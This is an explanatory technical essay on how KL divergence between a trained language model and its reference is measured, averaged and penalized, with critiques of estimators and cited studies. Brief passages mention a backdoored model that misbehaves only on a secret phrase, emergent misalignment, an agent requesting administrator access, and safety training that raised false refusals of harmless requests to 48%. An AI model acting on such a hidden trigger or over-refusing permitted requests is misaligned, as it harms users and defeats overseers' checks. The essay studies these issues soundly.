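Summing these values doesn't give the per-response KL, because the chat models didn't write the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its own responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, so text that follows a compliant opening carries at most about 4% of the weight in KL(π_aligned‖π_base). The experiment shows that the chat and base models continue a harmful answer in similar ways once it has begun, but not how much they differ in the later part of a refusal, where nearly all the weight lies.

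In another experiment in the same paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and sampled responses from the fine-tuned model. They then computed its divergence from the original chat model, KL(π‖π_ref), at each position. Here the sum over positions does estimate the per-response KL, because the prefixes come from the policy. After only a few gradient steps, the first few tokens had again changed most. Both experiments concern harmful requests, where the opening words usually show whether the model will refuse or comply, so they are weak evidence about other prompts.

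Reinforcement learning on mathematics gives a different pattern. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One was trained using DAPO, without a KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the team compared that model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position.

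More than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence for the DAPO model, and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the beginning of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Individual responses often departed from this pattern, with large differences at scattered positions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed many more positions and raised divergence along the whole response, though divergence was still highest near the start.

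The Qwen Pilot Team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. To calculate it, they take the KL from each model's distribution to the average of the two distributions, then take the mean of the two KL values. The result is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The team also applied top-p truncation to both models, which can make the KL infinite but leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence finite. The pattern was similar when they estimated the full distributions.

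The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so it barely reflects some differences that matter for a KL total. Suppose the policy is certain of a token to which the reference gives a probability of 1%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.665 nats and KL(π‖π_ref) is 4.6 nats. If the reference gives the token a probability of one in a billion, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.693 nats, but the KL rises to 20.7 nats.

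The share of unchanged positions is also a poor guide to the total KL. Suppose 98% of the positions in a 10,000-token response have a KL of 0.001 nats and the other 2% have 0.5 nats. The per-response KL is then about 110 nats, of which the 200 changed positions contribute 100. The per-token KL is 0.011 nats, which is far from the value at either kind of position. The Qwen Pilot Team compared two limits on how far an update could raise a token's probability when training a 7-billion-parameter model. The stricter limit left more positions unchanged, but the largest divergences were greater.

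The team plotted position as a fraction of the response's length. The first 5% of a 10,000-token response is 500 tokens, so a high average "near the beginning" covers far more text than the few opening tokens in the safety experiments. The plot also doesn't show whether a response twice as long contains twice the divergence. It plausibly would if training mainly changes decisions between steps of reasoning, since longer responses contain more of those decisions.

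A model may also differ most from its starting point well after the first tokens. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to begin each response with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision on whether to comply. They compared the trained model with an untrained model given the same system prompt, which asked for this format. The trained model's divergence from the untrained one was spread over the positions before the decision, peaked near it and then faded.

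The method limits what this curve can show. For each held-out conversation, Ma and colleagues took the base model's most likely reply without the special system prompt and computed the exact next-token KL along that fixed text. The text contains no assessment or decision. The marked decision position comes from the models' own responses, so the curve and the marker refer to different texts. As with the fixed harmful answers, the trained model would rarely write these prefixes, so the sum over positions does not estimate KL(π‖π_ref).

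Ma and colleagues also compared both models with a base model with neither the training nor the prompt. Both diverged sharply from it at the first token and stayed apart throughout. The untrained model had the same weights as the base model, so the prompt alone caused its divergence.

### When multiplying by length gives the right answer

For a given set of responses, the mean KL per token, taken over all tokens, times the mean response length is exactly the mean KL per response. In the opening example, 0.01 × 500 = 5 nats. This holds wherever the divergence occurs, because the multiplication only reverses the division by the number of tokens. The mean length must cover the same responses as the KL. In TRL, "completions/mean_length" includes truncated responses, while "completions/mean_terminated_length" counts only responses that ended by themselves, so the second is the right choice when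 the KL excludes truncated responses. Both lengths leave out text returned by tools, such as search results, and so does the KL.

The mean of per-response means doesn't convert in this way. In the example, 0.028 × 500 is about 14 nats, almost three times the correct value. The exact relation is

mean sum per response = (mean of per-response means × mean length) + covariance between divergence per token and length

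where the covariance is about −9 nats in the example. It is zero when all responses have the same length, and the multiplication is then correct. Otherwise the developer needs the value for each response, and with those it is easier to compute the sums directly.

Averaging over training steps can cause the same error. TRL averages its metrics over all the steps since the last log entry. Suppose two steps have equal numbers of responses. The first has a KL of 0.02 nats per token and a mean length of 300 tokens, and the second has 0.01 nats per token and 2,000 tokens. The log shows averages of 0.015 and 1,150, whose product is about 17 nats, but the mean per-response KL is (6 + 20)/2 = 13 nats. Multiplying within each step before averaging avoids this error.

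Using a per-token figure to predict the KL at another length assumes that the added positions have the same average divergence as the measured ones. The studies above give little reason to expect this. When the opening tokens have changed most, the prediction for longer responses is too high, as in the earlier example, where it was 82 nats and the true value was 6. The prediction is too low when the changes come late. If the models differ by 0.001 nats per token for the first 500 tokens and by 0.02 after that, a developer who measured only the first 500 tokens would predict 2 nats for a 2,000-token response, but the true value is 30.5.

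The longest responses in a batch may have a quite different average divergence per token from the batch as a whole, so a batch mean of 0.01 nats per token doesn't imply that responses of 30,000 tokens have a divergence of 300 nats. A developer who needs a figure for long responses has to sample them to the length that users will allow and add up the next-token divergences.

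## Over which prompts is the figure averaged?

A reported KL is an average over a set of prompts. For a value from a training log, that set is normally the prompts the policy was training on at that step.

Very different policies can have the same average KL. Suppose one policy has moved 100 nats from the reference on 1% of prompts and not at all on the others, while a second has moved 1 nat on every prompt. Both average 1 nat. If a developer measures the first policy on a prompt set that lacks the affected 1%, the figure is zero. This can happen by chance, since a random batch of 64 prompts has a 53% chance of containing no affected prompt. The logged KL would then be zero for about half the batches and at least 1.6 nats for the rest.

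Because KL is never negative, the average limits how many prompts can have a high value. With an average of 1 nat, at most 1% of prompts can have 100 nats or more. This limit is weak for a safety argument. If the reference assigns a response a probability of one in a million and the policy always produces it, the KL on that prompt is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. A policy with an average of 1 nat could do this on 7% of prompts.

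Measurements on real models can be just as uneven. In *DeltaPrompts*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a large vision-language model with a smaller one they were training to imitate it. For each of 139,000 questions about charts and documents, they sampled 16 responses from each model and estimated the KL between the two distributions of final answers. The estimate was zero on 69% of the questions. The mean over all the questions was 0.11, so the remaining 31% averaged about 0.35. Those remaining questions were also less varied than the full set, which Jung and colleagues attributed to a narrow range of systematic failures in the smaller model.

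They then had the large model write new questions and kept the ones on which the two models' answers differed. The mean on that set was 0.38, more than three times the earlier figure, although the models were the same. The models were a teacher and a student, not a policy and its reference, and the estimates ignore differences in reasoning that lead to the same answer. But the choice of prompts can change a policy's KL figure in the same way.

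### Moving to a different set of prompts

A developer who knows the average on one prompt set may want to infer the average on another. Let D(x) be the KL on prompt x, p(x) the prompt's frequency in the measured set, and q(x) its frequency in the new set. Then

Σ_x q(x) · D(x) = Σ_x p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · D(x) ≤ R · Σ_x p(x) · D(x)

where R is the largest value of q(x)/p(x) for any prompt. The new average is at most R times the old one. In this invented example, each kind of prompt has the same KL in training and in use:

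| Kind of prompt | KL in nats | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1 | 90% | 30% |
| General questions | 0.5 | 9% | 65% |
| Requests that sound harmful | 40 | 1% | 5% |
| Average KL in nats | | 1.3 | 2.6 |

General questions are 7.2 times as common in use as in training, the largest ratio of any category. Someone who knows only the training average and the shares can conclude that the average in use is at most 9.7 nats. The bound is loose because it must allow for all the divergence falling on general questions.

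Separate KL figures for each kind of prompt are more useful than one average, because readers can use them to compute the average for any mix of prompts. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) plots reward against KL(π‖π_ref) separately for each of four training tasks. On three of them, combining reinforcement learning with improvements to the prompt reached the same reward at a lower KL than reinforcement learning alone. It did not on the fourth, mathematics, an exception that one average over the four tasks would have obscured. The paper attributes the exception to the different starting model used for that task.

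If a prompt occurs in the new set but never in the old one, R is infinite and we can't infer anything about the new average from the old one. The policy's behavior on that prompt depends on how its training generalizes, which the old average doesn't measure. Latif and colleagues had this problem because their training prompts all included a safety instruction missing from plain chat.

Strictly speaking, this is the usual situation, because almost every message a user writes is absent word for word from the training data. To apply the bound, a developer has to treat both sets of prompts as samples from broader distributions and compare how often each kind of prompt occurs. The comparison in the table relies on the assumption that users' general questions are like those in training. If users write in another language or attach long documents, the KL on their questions may be far from 0.5 nats.

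### One model on several prompt sets

Safety training can produce very different divergences on different prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to assess whether a request is malicious before answering it. They computed KL(π‖π_ref) at each token position on two datasets. It stayed high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data. Test results followed the same pattern. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

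The low divergence on general data doesn't show that safety training leaves unrelated behavior unchanged. The training mix included general reasoning problems, and the method removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with learning on them. The general dataset therefore resembles prompts on which the developers were trying to preserve performance. An average over the training prompts would also omit some of the prompts the developers collected, because they discarded the easiest tenth of each pool before training.

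The prompt set also changes along each of their curves. The value at a given position averages only the samples whose responses are at least that long, so the values at later positions come from prompts that lead to long responses. A curve could stay high because the policy differs from the reference throughout every response, or because it differs most on the prompts that lead to long responses.

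Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 5% of them. After safety training that included no such requests, the model refused 48%. When the developers added harmless requests to the training and rewarded helpful answers, it refused 22%.

These rates imply a minimum KL on the harmless requests. Sorting responses into refusals and other answers can only reduce the divergence between two models, and so can pooling the prompts. If the measured rates are exact, the average KL for the model that refused 48% is at least

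0.477 · ln(0.477/0.047) + 0.523 · ln(0.523/0.953) = 0.79 nats per response.

The actual value is probably much higher, because this calculation ignores the safety assessment that the trained model writes before its answer. A developer who measured only general data could miss this change, even though it affects users who are asking ordinary questions.

Some papers do report a KL outside the training domain. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a token-level KL of 0.08 between a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and its base model, measured on data from other domains. The paper presents this as a sign that the model stays relatively close to its base away from mathematics. Its scores on six tests of science, coding and instruction following each changed by less than one percentage point, which supports that reading.

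The KL figure is weaker support. If 0.08 is an average in nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a total divergence of 80 nats. The paper doesn't give the direction of the divergence or a value for mathematics prompts computed the same way, so the figure can't show whether the model moved less outside mathematics than within it.

### Can the KL on training prompts predict changes elsewhere?

An empirical relationship can exist without a mathematical bound. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty in others. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

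The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes for this relationship comes from a much smaller experiment than the language-model ones. A three-layer network first learned to classify images of digits and clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

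The KL value in training logs is normally an estimate of the opposite direction, KL(π‖π_ref). In the image experiment, that direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The size of the weight changes predicted it much less accurately, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. Their similarity score was based on which paragraphs a model represents as close to each other. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The models trained by reinforcement learning had also moved less in KL on the new task.

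A small KL on the training prompts is some evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, but it is not evidence that the KL is small on other prompts, where Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure it. They consider it infeasible to measure the shift on all of a large model's earlier tasks, because the set of those tasks is vast or even unbounded. They also measured the model's other abilities by an average test score, which would hardly change if the model behaved differently on one prompt in a thousand.

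The relationship may not hold for other kinds of training either. An attacker could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The KL on ordinary prompts and the loss of accuracy on benchmarks could then both stay close to zero, while responses to prompts containing the phrase changed completely. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger KL on the new task disrupts older abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

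### KL terms on chosen prompts

Developers can choose which prompts a KL penalty covers. The choice matters especially for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, so keeping the model close to the original on the training prompts affected its behavior on other prompts. But it also restricted the changes fine-tuning was meant to produce. The model learned a synthetic arithmetic task poorly because the task required behavior very different from the original model's.

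The protection may also be fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little more training without the penalty was enough to spread the misalignment. No one could have predicted this from a low KL at the end of the penalized run.

The method that worked best overall in their experiments mixes ordinary question-and-answer examples into the training data. They chose examples that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, and filtered out refusals. A developer could use a similar ranking to choose prompts for measuring KL, since a random sample of harmless prompts may contain few on which a misaligned model differs from an aligned one.

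*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the penalty only to prompts from an earlier task. The experimenters trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on chat. During the chat training, they computed a KL term on a stored set of 512 mathematics prompts and put no KL constraint on the chat prompts, so the policy was free to change where it needed to learn something new. The KL term from such a run reflects only how the policy has changed on mathematics prompts, even though it is training on chat.

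A set of 512 prompts can also miss uncommon kinds of problem. The experimenters drew the set at random from 50,000 training problems, so if a kind of problem makes up 0.1% of the total, the set has about a 60% chance of containing none. In some versions of the method, they also removed every prompt for which none of the reference model's eight responses was correct, so the KL covers only problems that the reference can sometimes solve.

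The KL on the stored prompts is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved on mathematics in general, because the penalty acts directly on those prompts. A developer would need to measure it on mathematics prompts that the penalty did not cover.

### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, every prompt after the first contains the policy's own earlier responses. Likewise, an agent that runs commands reads the results of the commands it chose. A change in the policy therefore changes the prompts it later receives, even if users and tools behave as before.

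The chain rule still applies, so the KL for a whole interaction is the expected sum of the KLs at each turn, as long as the histories come from interactions with the policy. User messages and tool outputs cancel out of the log-ratio because, given the same history, they have the same probability whichever model is responding.

Suppose an agent can begin a task by requesting administrator access. The policy does so in 20% of tasks and the reference in 1%. After such a request, the two models differ by 30 nats over the rest of the task. Without one, they agree. The first step contributes 0.43 nats to the KL and the rest contributes 0.2 × 30 = 6 nats, for a total of 6.4.

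If the developer instead measures the later steps on records of tasks that the reference carried out, only 1% of the histories include the request. The later steps then appear to contribute 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 nats, one twentieth of the true value. This factor of 20 is the ratio R from the earlier bound, because the policy produces histories that include the request 20 times as often as the reference.

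These ratios multiply over a long interaction. If each response in a history is 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the whole history is about 3,300 times as likely after 20 turns. A KL estimated from stored conversations with an older model can therefore be reasonable for the second turn but useless for the twentieth.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests whether the KL within a single response depends on which model wrote the earlier text. It compares the next-token distributions of base models and their versions trained with reinforcement learning, first along text written by the trained model and then along text from the base model. In both cases the KL was largest near the start of the response and fell sharply afterward. But the two measurements have to agree at the first token, where the prefix is only the prompt, and the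 prefixes can't differ much for the next few tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about interactions with many turns.

For many agents, the training log contains no KL from a reference model. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert reports that recent training methods for agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty. In TMax, a method for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. Training instabilities in TMax grew when the agent took more than 10 turns and were absent below 5, so a test limited to short tasks would have missed them. Lambert attributes such problems mainly to drift between the policy and the program that generates its responses.

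### When the training average is the right quantity

A defender of the usual practice can reply that an average is what a developer needs if users' prompts resemble the training prompts. When the two prompt distributions are the same, the average KL equals the divergence between the two models' joint distributions over users' prompts and the responses to them. Concentration then matters less, because if all the divergence falls on 1% of prompts, only 1% of requests are affected.

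This is a good reply if we want to know how often something happens across all use. It is less helpful when a single bad response could do great harm, or when people search for prompts that produce one. An attacker who finds a prompt in the affected 1% can send it every time, so the relevant figure is the KL on that prompt.

The most direct way to check whether training prompts resemble real requests is to measure the KL on real requests. The developer draws a random sample of them, with their full conversation histories, has the policy respond, and compares the average KL with the one from training. Whether the two averages agree matters more than whether the prompts look alike. Before release, the developer has only requests sent to earlier models, and users may ask a more capable model for different things.

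If the KL is similar on the training prompts and on held-out prompts from the same source, the policy has not changed more on the exact prompts it was trained on. This comparison does not show how much the policy has changed on prompts from other sources.

A developer can also train a classifier to tell training prompts from user prompts. If the best possible classifier does no better than guessing, the two distributions are the same. But this test can easily miss rare differences. Suppose that 0.1% of user prompts are of a kind absent from training and that the rest follow the training distribution. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, the best possible accuracy is 50.05%, which a test on 10,000 prompts could not distinguish from chance. If the KL on the rare prompts averages 1,000 nats, which is possible with long responses, they add 1 nat to the average over all user prompts.

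Comparing the model's internal activations may be a better way to measure how similar prompts are than comparing their wording. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that distance from the fine-tuning data, measured by activation similarity, strongly predicted how malicious a misaligned model's behavior was. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning and used distance to predict behavior, not KL. A developer could still use such distances to find user prompts unlike anything in training, then measure the KL on those prompts separately.

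## Does penalizing the estimate limit the divergence?

Training programs use the formulas for estimating KL both to measure the policy's divergence from the reference and to penalize it. A formula can give the right value for measurement without giving the right gradient for a penalty, and vice versa. The gradient describes how the KL would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have the wrong gradient

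GRPO code adds β times each token's k3 to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The software then differentiates the loss, treating the sampled text as fixed. But the KL depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's probabilities appear in the log-ratio, and they also determine how often the policy produces each response. For any estimate f(y),

∇E_π[f(y)] = E_π[∇f(y)] + E_π[f(y) · ∇log π(y)]

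Differentiating the sampled estimate gives only the first term. The second term, which accounts for the change in the samples, is missing.

Take the "yes" or "no" example again, with the reference at (0.5, 0.5) and the policy at (0.9, 0.1), and let p be the policy's probability of "yes". The slope of KL(π‖π_ref) with respect to p is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. It is positive, so a correct penalty pushes p back down towards 0.5. These are the slopes that the software computes:

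| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sample is "yes" | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| When the sample is "no" | −10.00 | 16.09 | 40.00 |
| Average | 0 | 2.20 | 4.44 |

The gradient of k1 averages to zero over samples from the policy. The reference's probabilities don't depend on the policy, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log π(y). Its average is the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is zero because that total is always one. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise to training without restraining the policy, whatever the value of β.

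The first term is zero for k1, so the second term, the average of the log-ratio times ∇log π(y), is the whole gradient of the KL. Differentiating k2 gives this product, so k2 has the right gradient even though its estimate of the KL was 23% too low in this example.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − r) · ∇log π(y), with r = π_ref(y)/π(y). The ∇log π(y) term averages to zero, as with k1. The −r · ∇log π(y) term averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which is 4.44 here. A k3 penalty in the loss therefore acts on KL(π_ref‖π), even though k3 estimates KL(π‖π_ref).

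Tang and Munos derive these three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They add that k3 restrains the model only through the correction r − 1, which Schulman introduced to reduce noise. The estimate k1 + λ(r − 1) has the same mean for every λ, but the penalty's strength is proportional to λ.

### What a k3 penalty allows

Both directions of the KL are zero when the policy equals the reference, so penalizing k3 still moves the policy toward the reference. Close to the reference, the two directions have almost the same slope. At (0.55, 0.45), the slopes are 0.201 for KL(π‖π_ref) and 0.202 for KL(π_ref‖π).

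The two penalties lead to different policies when the reward favors moving away from the reference. According to Tang and Munos, the optimum with KL(π_ref‖π) gives each response the probability β · π_ref(y) / (c − R(y)), where R is the reward and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 1 for "yes" and β = 0.455, the probability of "yes" is 0.82, compared with 0.9 under the intended penalty, so k3 is the stricter penalty in this case.

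Penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref) can let the policy give a far higher probability to a response that the reference almost never gives. Suppose that such a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. With KL(π‖π_ref), the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so its probability is still only 0.002%. With KL(π_ref‖π), the optimal policy gives the response a probability of 90%, and KL(π‖π_ref) is then about 18 nats. KL(π_ref‖π) penalizes the policy for making the reference's usual responses less likely, and the penalty is about the same however rare their replacement was. These figures are for exact optima; in a real run, the policy would have to produce the response at least once before training could reinforce it.

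Researchers disagree on whether to call this an error. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the k3 penalty corresponds exactly to a version of KL for unnormalized distributions and treats it as one option among several. Tang and Munos call it a bug because the developers intended to penalize KL(π‖π_ref).

### Putting the estimate in the reward

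Developers can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy-gradient algorithm treats each response's reward as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π(y). An estimate in the reward therefore supplies only the second term of the gradient formula, but for k1 that term is the whole gradient.

The average slopes for each placement in the example are:

| | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
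|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| k2 | 2.20 | −1.12 | 1.07 |
| k3 | 4.44 | −2.25 | 2.20 |

With k3 in the reward, the slope has the wrong sign in this example, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. k3 is 2.39 for "no" and 0.14 for "yes", so training penalizes "no" more, although the policy already gives it less often than the reference does. The policy then gives "no" even less often, and the push grows stronger. The sign is right in some other cases, such as when a response has a probability of 1% under the reference and 20% under the policy. There, k3 in the reward pushes the response's probability down.

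Using k3 in both places restores the correct gradient because k3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL. Using k2 in both places gives the gradient of k2's mean, and that mean isn't equal to the KL.

### Effects on later tokens

An early token also changes which prefixes come later. The correct gradient of the per-response KL multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the current token can't affect them. Differentiating the penalty token by token also leaves out the later log-ratios.

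The omission can be large. In the earlier example, an agent requests administrator access in 20% of tasks and the reference does so in 1%. After a request, the two differ by 30 nats over the rest of the task. The slope of the KL with respect to the probability of a request is therefore 33.2, of which 3.2 comes from the request itself and 30 from what follows. The gradient of a token-level penalty includes only the 3.2. The penalty also applies to the later differences where they occur, but it doesn't discourage the request for leading to them.

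k1 in the reward has no such gap if the algorithm credits each token with the log-ratios that follow it. Token-level k3 in the loss has a further problem. It averages KL(π_ref‖π) for the next token over prefixes that the policy wrote, and Tang and Munos note that the result isn't even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### Tests at low and high KL

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a choice among 100 options, where they could compute the exact gradient. They repeated each experiment 100 times, usually with four samples per update. When they started the policy away from the reference and trained it only to reduce the KL, k1 in the loss made the KL rise, probably because its noise moved the parameters at random. k3 in the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the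 policy close to the intended optimum, and closer with more samples per update. k3 in the loss led instead to the optimum for KL(π_ref‖π).

Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. At a given reward, KL was highest with k1 in the loss. Training with k3 in the loss and training with the correct gradient, both with β = 0.001, produced similar curves of reward against KL(π‖π_ref). They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions to be nearly equal. They expected that longer training might separate them.

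In a high-KL test, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model by minimizing KL(π‖π_ref) on the smaller model's own responses. There was no reward, so the result depended entirely on the KL gradient. Token-level k3 made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

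In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) also found large differences between the estimators. They trained diffusion language models, which fill in a response over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right, and applied the KL penalty to whole responses, using an approximation of each response's log-probability. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k1 collapsed, training with k3 stopped improving at a low reward, and training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. k3 was also unreliable on whole responses in the film-review measurements.

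### Tests on benchmark scores

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The results with fresh samples were:

- k1 in the loss was often unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, while the paper's text and figure caption disagree about 0.1.
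- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models.
- k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward were both stable, and lower values of β gave higher scores.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on two mathematics tests and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. The average relative gain was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences for Qwen, and 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences for Llama. In a shorter experiment with Qwen, putting k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat putting k3 in the loss alone.

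They repeated the comparison with stale samples, which arise when a system generates responses while training continues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle at three levels of staleness, and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at one level. Training was unstable with no KL penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or with k3 in the loss.

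None of the four versions has an unbiased gradient when the samples are stale, so bias alone can't explain which runs were stable. The direction of the gradient fits the results better. The two stable versions pull the policy towards the reference, while the other two add only noise or can push the policy away.

### Does the bias of k3 in the loss matter?

Both papers advise against k1 in the loss, and the collapses with k3 in the reward are also clear. The papers seem to disagree about k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO. Tang and Munos found little difference from the correct gradient at low KL, while Shah and colleagues found consistently lower scores.

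The two results are compatible, because the first comparison is at equal KL and the second is at equal β. The same β can penalize more strongly with k3 than with k1, as in the "yes" and "no" example, where the slope was twice as large. Lower values of β gave higher scores for both versions, and 0.05 was the lowest value in the main experiments. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Reporting KL(π‖π_ref) for each run would help settle this, but the paper plots KL(π_ref‖π), which was lower with k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues say that this lower KL doesn't directly explain the difference in scores.

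The gradient matters more in a run that moves far from the reference, as the imitation experiment shows. It may also matter for rare behavior in a run with a low average KL, because a newly common response affects the two KL directions so differently, but neither paper tested that. On a code-reasoning task, Shah and colleagues got the best scores with no KL penalty, so test scores don't reliably show how well a penalty restrains the policy.

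### Corrections to the gradient

*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by the weight w = π/π_old and differentiates the product. On a fresh sample the weight equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the missing second term. The two terms add up to

k3 · ∇log π + (1 − r) · ∇log π = −log r · ∇log π

This equals the gradient of k2 for every sample. The correction also removes the extreme gradients that DeepSeek-AI blamed for unstable training. If the reference gives a token 500,000 times the probability that the policy does, the coefficient on ∇log π has a magnitude of about 500,000 with plain k3 and about 13 with the correction. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) also finds that common code omits importance weights when samples are stale, and proposes a correction. A token-level correction still leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

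In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues add the later log-ratios back. They had found that putting k1 in the reward made training collapse on all three of their models, although this was the correct choice in Shah and colleagues' experiments. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt's responses from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Shah and colleagues' main experiments used an algorithm without this division.

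Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation can distort the penalty. If every response to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only by β times the log-ratio. The division then cancels β, so the penalty is as strong at β = 0.001 as at β = 1. Yao and colleagues avoid this by normalizing only the task reward, then subtracting, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward.

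With a 30-billion-parameter model, their method solved 64% of the 2024 AIME problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 51% with the usual KL term in the loss. But with a 4-billion-parameter model, it solved 41%, against 47% with the usual term. They also report less drift, but they measured it with "PPO-KL", which in verl is the name of a metric that doesn't involve the reference.

Two papers from 2026 deal with stale samples. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) use the fact that, under the optimal policy, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response. In the "yes" and "no" example, it is 1 − 0.455 × 0.588 = 0.73 for "yes" and 0 + 0.455 × 1.609 = 0.73 for "no". Subtracting the group's average therefore leaves zero for every response, so the update doesn't push the policy away from the optimum, whichever model wrote the responses.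 For the class of updates they study, the only alternative is to weight each response as a whole, which is impractical for long responses. Their result applies at the optimum, and the update can still point in the wrong direction elsewhere.

In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) prove a stronger result for token weights combined with all later log-ratios. Under their assumptions, the average update is zero only at the optimum. In seven comparisons using stale or reused samples, their practical method had higher average accuracy than GRPO, by up to 2.6 percentage points.

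The practical method departs from the theorem in ways that affect how well it limits KL. Its recommended setting caps each token's log-ratio at 0.05 when computing the penalty. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the policy is certain to choose it, the token's log-ratio is 20.7, but it adds no more to the penalty than a token with a log-ratio of 0.05.

### β as a price

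Even with a perfect gradient, β only sets the penalty per nat, so the policy can diverge as far as the reward justifies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on the KL for a suitable choice of multiplier. The limit that corresponds to a given β depends on the reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the policy with the least KL for a required average reward has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with 1/β as the multiplier.

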